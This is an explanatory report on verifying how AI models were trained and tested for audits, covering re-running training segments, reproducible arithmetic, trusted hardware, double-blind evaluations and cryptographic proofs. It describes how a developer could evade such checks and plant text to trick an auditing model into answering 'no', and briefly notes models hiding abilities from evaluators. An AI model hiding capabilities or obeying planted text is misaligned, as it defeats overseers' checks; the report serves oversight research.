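The savings depended on the type of cheating. When the company had used the wrong learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) in five steps out of 100, the auditor needed 12 draws instead of 37 for a 90 percent chance of picking a false step. The audit time fell by only 49 percent, because re-running a step can mean repeating several earlier ones to reach it from the last checkpoint. When the company had skipped five updates, none of them ranked as unusual. The auditor then needed 46 draws, and the audit took 38 percent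 longer than one that sampled at random. Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers using knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have.

A more serious problem is that the company supplies the figures that guide the search. *SciCheck* tested three statistical detectors on runs in which the developer had copied genuine-looking statistics into the fabricated part. The best detector rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 percent of the time, little better than chance. Re-running segments caught the fabricated runs that the detectors could not, provided that a fabricated segment was drawn. Marsh should therefore choose a good share of its segments at random, whatever the record looks like.

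An auditor can also choose which segments to re-run without relying on the developer's figures. *Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning by a cloud company, which divides each training step into groups of neighbouring layers. Poisoned data has to enter through the first group, so a client worried about poisoning can check only that group at every step, which takes far less computation than re-running whole steps.

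### How close a match should be

An auditor also needs a rule for how much a re-run may differ from the recorded result. Honest developers will fail because of rounding if the limit is too strict, but a dishonest one can hide changes if it is too loose. In *SciCheck*, one forged run passed even though the auditor had sampled a partly fabricated segment. The segment's error was 0.58, under the 0.65 limit for that type of model, whose honest re-runs varied a good deal.

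In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that a single distance between two sets of weights is the wrong test, because it can miss a change concentrated in a few weights and because common training settings shrink the differences before they reach the weights. Their method instead compares gradients, the corrections that training computes before it updates the weights. The auditor re-runs an interval, then uses the same documents to compute one gradient from its own final weights and another from the recorded ones. It sorts the differences between the gradients by size and checks them at many points from smallest to largest, so that a few large discrepancies are not averaged away. Su and colleagues set the limits at three times the differences they measured between honest gradients on ten kinds of chip from two manufacturers.

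They tested the method against a company that pushed a model towards chosen wrong answers as far as each test would allow. The targets were questions on which the model was already nearly undecided. On a language model with 4 billion parameters, of which the company trained a small part, the distance test blocked every attempt when the auditor compared the weights after each step, but none when it compared them only every 2,000 steps. The gradient test blocked every attempt in both cases. The memorisation test let 86 percent through, the same as with no test. This result understates how well Choi and colleagues' full method would do, because it uses memorisation to choose segments and then checks those segments by re-running them.

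The experiment is also a good argument for examining the training as well as the finished model. In a longer test on an image classifier, the company changed all ten of its chosen answers, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent, so an auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Su and colleagues report that no attack succeeded, but this result covers only the intervals that the auditor opened. In the arrangement they recommend, a committee of five re-runs 25 of the 500 intervals, which adds 14.3 percent to the amount of computation. A change confined to one interval would go undetected 95 percent of the time, so the company pays a deposit that it loses if the committee rejects any interval.

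Honest developers could lose their deposits too. In transfer tests, limits set using one dataset wrongly rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest intervals from another. At that rate, an honest developer would fail at least one of 25 checks about a quarter of the time. At the tests' average rate of 0.055 percent, it would do so just over 1 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore set the limits using data like the developer's own. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every bit to match, so the developer and the auditor need the same type of chip and software.

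### Checking during the run

Saving a checkpoint at every step would make it harder to hide anything in the record, but it would take far more storage. Su and colleagues calculate that doing so for a million-step run that trains only 25 million weights would take about 90 terabytes. Saving one checkpoint every 2,000 steps takes under 50 gigabytes.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a fingerprint of the model's weights at every training step instead of saving the whole step. To make the fingerprint, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers to get a much smaller set, then hashes the result. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so the developer cannot swap in other weights between steps unless the swap leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Such a swap must alter many weights at once, which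 makes it easier to catch in other ways. The software signs each entry in the record and links it to the previous one.

It also re-runs about 1 percent of the steps during training, choosing each one only after the developer has committed to its result. If re-running a tampered step always reveals the tampering, a developer who tampers with 300 steps has about a 95 percent chance of being caught, and one who tampers with 10 has about a 10 percent chance. The auditor checks the chain of entries and confirms that the final weights belong to that chain, without having to repeat any training itself.

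Liu and Sharma tried this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They measured this on two chips working together, where much of the checking could happen while the chips waited for data from each other. A leading developer's run uses thousands of chips, and nobody has shown that the overhead stays as low at that scale. The method found undeclared data that the memorisation test missed. On the smallest model, Liu and Sharma also tried altering the weights while preserving the fingerprint, and the method still exposed every altered version they report.

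All of this depends on the program that makes the fingerprints and signs the entries. It runs on the developer's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy its secrets, imitate it or change it without breaking the record. They disguise its code to make this difficult, and they describe part of the protection around it as "best-effort". That may be enough in an academic competition, where they hope researchers will use the program. Alder would have far more to gain from taking the program apart, and could work on it in private with no time limit. A cryptographic proof could replace the disguised program but would be much slower.

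### Who gets to see the data

Re-running a segment requires its data and weights, so somebody or something has to have them. The schemes differ in who that is.

| Scheme | Who re-runs the samples | What the checking party receives | What it does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The auditor | All data, code and checkpoints | Nothing is withheld |
| *SciCheck* | Another scientist | The dataset and the sampled checkpoints | The other checkpoints |
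| Su and colleagues | A committee | The dataset and the checkpoints around sampled intervals | The other checkpoints |
| Xia and colleagues | The client or its auditor | The data and checkpoints needed for the sampled steps | The other checkpoints |
| Liu and Sharma | A program on the developer's computers | The starting and final weights, and hashes of the data | The training method, and any text it does not already have |
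| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | A sealed part of the cloud company's processor | Hashes and the result of each check | The weights |

Only Liu and Sharma's method is designed to hide the training text from the checker. It stores a hash of every short run of tokens, so Marsh could hash the forbidden virus sequences and look for matches. Marsh would find exact copies but miss a sequence Alder wrote in a different notation. If the record were public, a publisher could search it for its books in the same way, which a developer worried about copyright claims would not want.

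AFTUNE instead hides the cloud company's model weights from the client, which supplies the training data. During fine-tuning, the company sends the client hashes of the intermediate results. The client later chooses which blocks to check, and a trusted execution environment on the company's side re-runs them and reports whether the results match the hashes. In tests on a model with 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE made training 11 to 28 percent slower and required 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Each check took between 30 seconds and two minutes. The system can check the model's answers in a similar way.

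Alder could put its training data inside such an environment as well, so that Marsh learned only whether each segment passed. Marsh would then have to trust the processor and could not read the data. A matching re-run establishes that Alder trained on the files it declared, but someone still has to check those files for dangerous material such as a virus sequence. An auditor that cannot open the files can find only what it thought to search for.

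## Making training reproducible to the last bit

Marsh needs a tolerance only because honest re-runs give slightly different numbers. If a re-run always reproduced the recorded numbers exactly, Marsh could compare two hashes and reject any mismatch. Re-runs differ because of rounding. Chips store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after nearly every operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

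The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds after each step. If a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but behave in the same way. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.2 last gives a slightly different answer from adding it second.

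Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI training, splits each sum among thousands of parallel workers and combines their subtotals. Different types of GPU split the work differently. Some programs also add the subtotals in whatever order they arrive, so even one GPU can produce different results for the same sum.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and random seed and with the settings meant to remove randomness switched on. The three trained models were about equally accurate, at 89.9 to 90.7 percent, but scored the same test image differently. The settings make a program deterministic, so it gives the same result every time on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, which requires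 the same result on different machines.

### What an exact match adds

An exact comparison would have caught the forged segment that went undetected in SciCheck's tests, because even one undeclared document in a replayed step changes the hash. It also prevents honest developers from failing because of rounding.

The June 2026 working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which is about checks between rival states, lists three possible causes of a mismatch: a false description of how the computation ran, a technical fault, or a different computation from the one claimed. A developer caught altering its weights would probably blame a faulty chip, so the developer and the auditor should agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

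Exactness also does not improve Marsh's chance of picking a false segment.

### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches between different GPUs by having the developer record some of its rounding. The developer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each intermediate stage, such as a layer of the network. Rounding removes most of the differences between their results, because these arise in the extra digits. A difference remains when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary, because one party then rounds up and the other down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

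The developer logs its rounding direction only when its result is far enough from a number that 32 bits can represent exactly, because copying the direction near such a number could cause a mismatch. Suppose the developer's result is just above a representable number and the auditor's is just below it. Both would normally round to that number, but an auditor who copied "down" would round to the next number below.

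The method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU, for both the image classifier, with 23 million parameters, and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Reproducible training also lets the parties settle disputes with little computation. Each party hashes its checkpoints, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. If the final hashes differ, the parties compare the hashes for each half of the run, then split the earliest part that differs and compare again, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the first segment on which they disagree, and a judge can re-run that segment alone. Marsh could use the result as evidence if Alder denied cheating, and Alder could use it to rebut a false accusation.

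The scheme is "optimistic", meaning that the auditor checks the work only if the client is suspicious. To check it, the auditor repeats the entire training, which is affordable for a small model but not for Alder's.

### Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further and fixed the order of the arithmetic. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any step of its training on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU and should get the published result to the last bit.

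A library called RepOps performs the arithmetic. It adds the terms of every sum in one fixed order on all hardware. Chips can compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding or two, and RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero while NVIDIA's normally do not, so RepOps makes every chip treat them as zero, because in general it can use only behavior that every machine supports.

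The same seed gives different sequences of random numbers on different chips. RepOps avoids this by calculating the *i*-th random number directly from the seed and *i*, so the result does not depend on how a chip divides its work.

The order of the data must not depend on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues use the seed to arrange the documents into one long stream, which they cut into numbered windows of about 4,100 tokens. With *R* GPUs, GPU number *r* reads the windows whose numbers leave a remainder of *r* when divided by *R*. Adding GPUs changes which GPU reads each window, but not which windows belong to each training step.

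At every step, the cluster published hashes of the data, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser state (the running averages that the training code uses to size its updates). To replay a step, a single device recomputes the gradient from each of the cluster's 48 GPUs in turn, adds the gradients in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and compares its hashes with the published ones.

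The training run processed 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Most steps used 4.72 million tokens, but the first 4 billion tokens went through in smaller batches and the last 40 billion in batches twice as large. Judging by the speed of one eight-GPU machine, a single high-end GPU would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay them all. Gensyn released checkpoints every 100 steps, so an auditor checking a step midway between two checkpoints would first have to replay about 50 others.

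Donaghy and colleagues write that their method guarantees "that the model was trained exactly as declared". That is true only if every step is replayed, a job they hope many volunteers will share. An auditor working alone could replay only a sample of the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints, and would probably miss a single false one. Even one typical step can hold about 3,500 documents of average length, far more than a backdoor may need.

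### What Open-1B cost

The run took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each, of which 27.8 days were spent training. Donaghy and colleagues put the cost of reproducibility at about five times that of the same training in optimised PyTorch, the standard software. Their measurements, in thousands of tokens per second, show what that figure includes:

| Software | One machine | Six machines | Slowdown on six |
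|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288 | 1,136 | – |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23.6 | 129.1 | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40.0 | 169.4 | 6.7 times |

The fivefold figure leaves out hashing, although the released run hashed every step. The cluster's slow network also lowered the figure by slowing PyTorch more than RepOps. On one machine, the slowdown without hashing was 6.8-fold, so it would probably be more than fivefold on a cluster with a fast network. Hashing took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step, mainly because the data had to leave the GPU first, but Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of that time.

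Slow training also made the model worse. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as much data. RepOps was too slow for Gensyn to train on that much. Gensyn also used 8-bit arithmetic to recover some speed, and Open-1B ended with a loss about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch model trained on the same documents in the same order. This means Open-1B gave the correct next token roughly 18 percent less probability on average.

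### Using the method on a secret run

The arithmetic does not require the data to be public. Alder could show Marsh in confidence everything that Gensyn published: the documents and their order, the seed, the code, the checkpoints with their optimiser state, and the hash of every step. Marsh could then work on an isolated cluster of any supported chips it owned, which would be an advantage over methods that need the developer's own type of chip.

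Model size would be a problem. Open-1B's weights and optimiser state take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, stored the same way, would need about 10 terabytes, so Marsh would need its own cluster, though a smaller one than Alder's.

RepOps is proprietary, which matters for a private audit because Alder and Marsh would both run the same library. A flaw or hidden change in it would affect both results equally, and the hashes would still match. Marsh would therefore need to inspect the source code. Better still, someone else could write a second library to the same rules, and Marsh could check that the two agree. Gensyn's *Verde* page describes the company's plan for a worldwide market in computing power, in which this software would check the work of untrusted suppliers, so Gensyn has a commercial interest in the method and perhaps in keeping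 control of the library.

Open-1B also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning, Alder could record the model's attempts at its tasks, but Marsh would also have to reproduce the model's inference to confirm that the model produced them.

### Whether the largest runs could be deterministic

Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible" and conclude that auditors cannot verify a model by checking for equal output. Open-1B is a counterexample to the first claim, but it is small and was expensive to train for its size, so it leaves open whether a leading developer could afford to train reproducibly.

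The best evidence that a large training run can be made reproducible to the last bit comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on models trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, describes software that makes all of training and inference deterministic "with minimal performance overhead". Each processing unit in a GPU now stores its subtotals in a separate area, and the program adds them in a fixed order rather than in order of arrival. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's standard library for multiplying matrices and gave up a common way of speeding up small multiplications. It says that other optimisations made up for the lost speed in most major cases.

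DeepSeek did this for its own benefit. When a run goes wrong, engineers can repeat it exactly to find the cause, and reinforcement learning is more stable when training and inference agree to the last bit. Developers therefore have their own reasons to want what auditors are asking for. But the report's description of this software gives no figure for the overhead, and it claims repeatable results only within DeepSeek's own system, not identical bits on another manufacturer's chips.

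A commenter on the June working paper objected that a single component that varies is enough to break exact replay, that much of the software belongs to vendors who do not share the code, and that any update may undo the work. The paper's author replied that determinism is already normal for inference, which the commenter accepted while maintaining that training is harder. DeepSeek's experience supports both views, since it achieved determinism but had to replace a vendor's library to do so. Updates threaten an audit less than a permanent monitoring system, because Marsh needs only the software versions used in one run. If Alder changed versions during the run, it would have to keep them all.

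*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests a way to avoid slowing the developer down. The developer would let its chips add numbers in their usual order, provided that the order did not depend on which subtotal arrived first. It would record the type of chip, the software, the batch sizes and how it divided the work. The auditor would imitate that order on other hardware. Even if this ran ten times slower, replaying 1 percent of a run would cost about a tenth as much as the run, whereas Open-1B's method makes the entire run several times more expensive. So far, the author has demonstrated this only for inference, on a model with 4 billion parameters.

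Other estimates of the slowdown are much lower than Gensyn's, though they measure different things. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20 percent in matrix multiplication speed when programmers fix the order of addition for inference. *CertiSum* (2026) reports training that matches bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the number of GPUs changes, and that is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. It uses 4-bit numbers, which are faster to process anyway, so the comparison does not show how much exactness slows training. Still, the method works on the two makes of GPU an auditor is most likely to have, and training audits are among its intended uses. The paper also cites an October 2026 post by NVIDIA on deterministic training at scale.

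For a single audit, Alder's training may only need to be deterministic, as long as Marsh can get the same type of chip and the same software. Otherwise Marsh would have to replay the samples on Alder's machines, and would need some reason to trust their output.

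## Trusting hardware that reports what it ran

When Marsh re-runs samples of the training, it checks only those segments. Supporters of attestation propose that the training chips sign a statement identifying the program they loaded. If that program hashes everything it reads and produces, the statement covers the whole run. Alder would then not need to make its arithmetic reproducible, because Marsh would not have to repeat any training.

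Chips can report what they ran if the training happens in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The processor encrypts everything in the sealed part's memory with a key that it creates each time it starts and never releases. The machine's operator controls the rest of the machine but is meant to be unable to read or alter what is inside the sealed part. On recent servers, the sealed part can hold an entire operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips extend the sealed part to the GPUs, with encrypted links between them.

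### From a signed report to a set of weights

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can find out what such a machine is running:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
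2. When the environment starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The chip signs these hashes, along with a random number that the auditor has just supplied and a public key created inside the environment. The random number proves that the report is new. The key lets the auditor send data that only the reported software can decrypt.
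4. The auditor checks the signature and the random number, then compares every hash with the value it expects.

Marsh can do the last step only if it knows which software each expected hash belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer built reproducibly from public source code, as Debian now requires of new packages. The lowest layers, which the chip maker keeps secret, are an exception.

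So far the report covers only software. To include the weights, the training program has to hash its own inputs and outputs and add the results before the chip signs. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that does this. In simplified form, the chip signs

H(program), *c*, H(data), H(settings), H(model design), H(weights),

where *c* is the auditor's random number. Marsh compares H(data) with the hash that Alder committed to before the run, and H(weights) with the hash on the certificate. If both match, Marsh has evidence for the first two claims in the certificate without having seen the data or the weights.

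The chip's signature shows only which program ran, so any further guarantee depends on what that program does. A training program that hashed a clean dataset and then opened a second file without reporting it would still get a valid signature. Marsh must therefore read the program or have someone it trusts read it.

Large datasets cause a further difficulty because they do not fit in the sealed memory. The program has to fetch documents from an ordinary disk, which Alder controls, so Alder could supply one version of a document for hashing and another for training. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each document at the moment the program reads it for training. Since training reads documents in random order, they use a hash that does not depend on order:

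MSH = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime,

where h turns a document and its position in the dataset into a large number. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. Including the position stops Alder from supplying document 7 when the program asks for document 12.

### How much training has run this way

AICert, the proof of concept by Aguirre and Millet, uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older and more widespread security chip found in most servers. The TPM stores hashes of the firmware and system files as the machine starts, then hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and signs them all. It does not encrypt memory, so it gives weaker protection against an operator who tampers with the program while it runs.

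On its *AICert* page, Mithril Security calls the resulting certificate "irrefutable proof" of where a model came from. The company specialises in this kind of secure hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. In its more modest joint report with the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the tool works only for fine-tuning, that it needs Microsoft's cloud and publicly available data, and that no third party had audited it. The need for public data means that the tool cannot yet serve a confidential audit. They also write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but say elsewhere that the project had not addressed poisoned data. The second statement is more reliable, because a certificate that Alder used certain files does not rule out a backdoor in those files.

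Chantasantitam and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch in a sealed environment, on a collection of books, using one Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing each document as it was read lengthened the run from 401 to 425 minutes. When the whole dataset fitted in the sealed memory, hashing and signing added about three seconds. They also fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters by training a small number of added weights, with an overhead of at most 2.3 percent. These figures exclude the overhead of the sealed environment itself, because the comparison runs also took place in one.

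Leading developers train on thousands of GPUs rather than one. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, including the question of what to do if some of the machines are corrupt. Speed is also a concern because GPUs that share a training run must repeatedly combine their gradients, and *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) notes that a secure system has to encrypt and authenticate all of that traffic. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes the current technology as typically unsuitable for large-scale training.

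*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for GPUs that have no sealed mode. A sealed processor holds the weights and generates the random numbers, while ordinary GPUs do the heavy arithmetic. The processor recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' results. Like any spot check, this can miss wrong results outside the sample.

### Testing a model inside a sealed environment

The hardware approach has got further with testing finished models, which takes far less computation than training them. It also addresses the conflict described earlier, in which Alder will not hand over its weights and Marsh will not hand over its questions. Both can send their files, encrypted, to a sealed environment that neither can look into.

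*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for this. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The developer and the auditor each check the environment's signed report, then upload their encrypted files. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result. The chip signs that result together with hashes of the weights and the test, and the signed record goes into a public log. This is almost exactly what Marsh needs for the third claim in a certificate, that these particular weights have the stated properties.

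The prototype was slow and expensive because the sealed environments it used, from Amazon's cloud service, had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compared the cost with unsealed machines:

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
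| Unsealed, four processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Unsealed GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues reported that using a sealed processor cost 2.2 times as much as using an ordinary one and 21.7 times as much as using a GPU. By their own prices, however, 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU, and the sealed processor cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expected that sealed GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, and later systems have had much lower overhead.

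The lower accuracy matters more for a certificate. To fit the model into the available memory, Schnabl and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits, whereas the GPU ran the 16-bit version. Their protocol can prove that the 4-bit model is a compressed copy of the 16-bit one, and they treat an audit of the copy as a valid approximation. But the copy has a different hash and, judging by these scores, behaves somewhat differently, so Marsh should certify the version that Alder intends to serve.

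### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a leading company's secret model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that used only the old, public GPT-2 model and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated both tests.

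*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the other partners as MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks; the Singapore AI Safety Institute; and AVERI, an auditing research institute. Miles Brundage, who proposed the AI Assurance Levels, is at AVERI and co-authored the technical report, so at least one leading advocate of institutional auditing also wants this hardware.

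The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts from an MLCommons reserve set that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

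In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the sealed environment and can switch it off, but has no other privilege. Both parties request and check the signed report. They may exchange dummy versions of the model or test so that each can write code that works with the other's. Then they upload the real files and review each other's code. The environment runs nothing until both have approved, and it sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

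The code under review may contain trade secrets, so each party can black out some passages, while software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include multiplying two matrices, for example, but not sending data over a network. The other party then knows that the hidden code cannot leak anything, although it cannot tell what the code computes.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or screen all of Google's code, because running Gemini with only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not reproduce the builds of the operating system, because that requires Google's private signing keys. Finally, the security argument depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the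 model under test, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues report that computing costs were no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort. They give no test scores, so the pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but not how Gemini performed.

The pilot also did nothing to tie the tested weights to those that Google serves. Google loaded the weights itself, and the report describes no hash of them that an evaluator could have compared with the public product. Google could have run a specially prepared model without breaking any of the protections described. Adding a hash of the weights to the signed result, as Schnabl and colleagues did, would identify the weights that were tested. Showing that users get the same weights would also require evidence from the machines that answer them.

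### Looking inside the model

Evaluators who only question a model can miss an ability that the model hides or that its developer has suppressed. Some therefore want to study the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued for giving outsiders secure access to these. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell worked, has since developed a design for providing it.

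In the Pour Demain design, the weights stay in a sealed environment and the auditor's code reaches them through a limited set of instruments. The auditor can record activations, alter them to see how the answers change, and trace which parts of the model handle a given input. Enough of these measurements could reveal much about the weights, so a separate layer monitors and restricts what leaves the environment. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture of this type. According to its abstract, the underlying hardware is ready for production, but the instruments still need to be built and tested.

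*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial that ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight sealed H200 GPUs with a tool that records activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the service that hosted the trial. The sealed mode slowed the model by about 7 percent in ordinary use and by 33 percent with the recording tool attached.

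Most of that difference arose because the tool has to interrupt between operations. Normally the processor sends the GPU one instruction that replays the hundreds of operations behind each token. With the tool, the processor sends them one at a time, and each message must cross an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma found nearly the same slowdown when they ran the operations one at a time without the tool. A tool that interrupted only the layers under study should therefore be faster.

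They also say that auditors in such an environment "know they're testing the correct weights". The environment can confirm that the weights have a particular hash, but an auditor needs other evidence that the hash belongs to the right model.

### Letting an AI model read the secrets

An auditor who receives only hashes of the training data can find only exact copies of known virus sequences. To get around this limit, a design called Auditor in a Box has an AI model read the secret material inside a sealed environment. The environment releases only an answer that both sides agreed beforehand to allow.

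Alder and Marsh would first write and sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the instructions to the model and the form of the output. For example, the model might read every document and report whether any contains instructions, in any form, for assembling a dangerous virus. If the plan allows only "yes" or "no", each run can reveal at most one bit about Alder's data, even if the model misbehaves. A weekly check would reveal at most 52 bits a year. To stop Alder from submitting a cleaned-up dataset, the environment could also check that the data's hash matches the one in the attested training record.

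The designers have built a working prototype, and they assume an opponent much like Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary. They have three main worries. First, the parties may find it hard to agree on wording when neither can fully predict its effect on unseen data. Second, the model will sometimes raise false alarms, so the designers propose letting the accused party appeal inside the environment by supplying more context or a follow-up question. Third, someone might keep rewording a submission until it passes, so a public log would record failed appeals to expose anyone who did this.

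The third worry is that Alder could plant text in its data that tricks the model into answering "no". Because the model is public, Alder could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. Keeping the model secret from Alder would make this harder, but then Alder would have to trust that Marsh's model did not leak other information through its answers. A majority vote among several models from different suppliers would reduce that risk. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests a similar idea on a sealed H100, with a second model from a different company supervising the first.

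### What the hardware cannot settle

Attestation shows what ran, but a program can run exactly as declared and still produce a dangerous model. The same hardware can also run tests and searches for danger and bind their results to the same hash, but someone still has to choose the tests and judge the results. Attestation also has to be in place before training starts. If Alder trained its model last year on ordinary machines, no chip can now sign a report of that run, though Marsh could still re-run parts of it from the saved checkpoints.

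Memory is a more temporary problem. FAR.AI's workshop report expressed doubt that the current technology was practical for models whose weights take up several terabytes. The eight GPUs in the GLM-5.1 trial have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so a model that large would need several machines that can attest as a group. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. One rack should be enough to test very large models, though a leading training run would still span many racks. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting the platform's security features. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in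 use.

The workshop report also warns that sealed environments give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so a developer that houses its own chips would need enclosures that prevent or record tampering.

Dependence on the chip maker is the hardest to remove. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for its chips, an attacker could forge reports. Trask and colleagues answer that the secret low-level software is identical for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim, and that auditors can reject outdated versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to defeat every maker's hardware, but the weights would be easier to steal because a thief would have to break only one.

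How much this matters depends on who the parties are. Alder and its regulator may both be willing to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which would lose a lot of business if caught helping a customer cheat. But a developer that trains on chips it designed would be vouching for itself. The problem is worse between rival states. Reports from hardware in an adversary's data centre are insufficient on their own, according to the workshop report. Parties who cannot agree on a chip maker to trust could use zero-knowledge proofs, which need no trusted hardware but take far more computation.

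## Proving facts about training without revealing the model or the data

Re-execution and attestation both require the public to trust an auditor, a committee or a chip maker. Some cryptographers want to eliminate that need for trust. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that a third party acceptable to both sides often does not exist. The auditor would need a deep understanding of model training and enough security to hold the developer's trade secrets, and would be expensive. METR's work at Anthropic shows that some developers can find an acceptable auditor, but METR's readers still had to trust its judgement about evidence they could not see.

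Another option is for several computers to train a model jointly on data that none of them can read. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that protecting this method against cheating could require sending 5 petabytes of data to train one eight-layer image network, which would cost $450,000 in network charges. They propose instead that the developer train the model in private and publish a zero-knowledge proof that it was trained as declared.

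### Turning training into equations

If Alder wanted to prove its training this way, it would go through these steps:

1. Alder publishes commitments to its data and trains the model, keeping the intermediate results.
2. It lays out the calculation as a large grid of numbers linked by simple equations. If a row contains *x*, *y* and their product *z*, for example, the equation is *xy* − *z* = 0. Functions with no simple formula become entries in a public lookup table.
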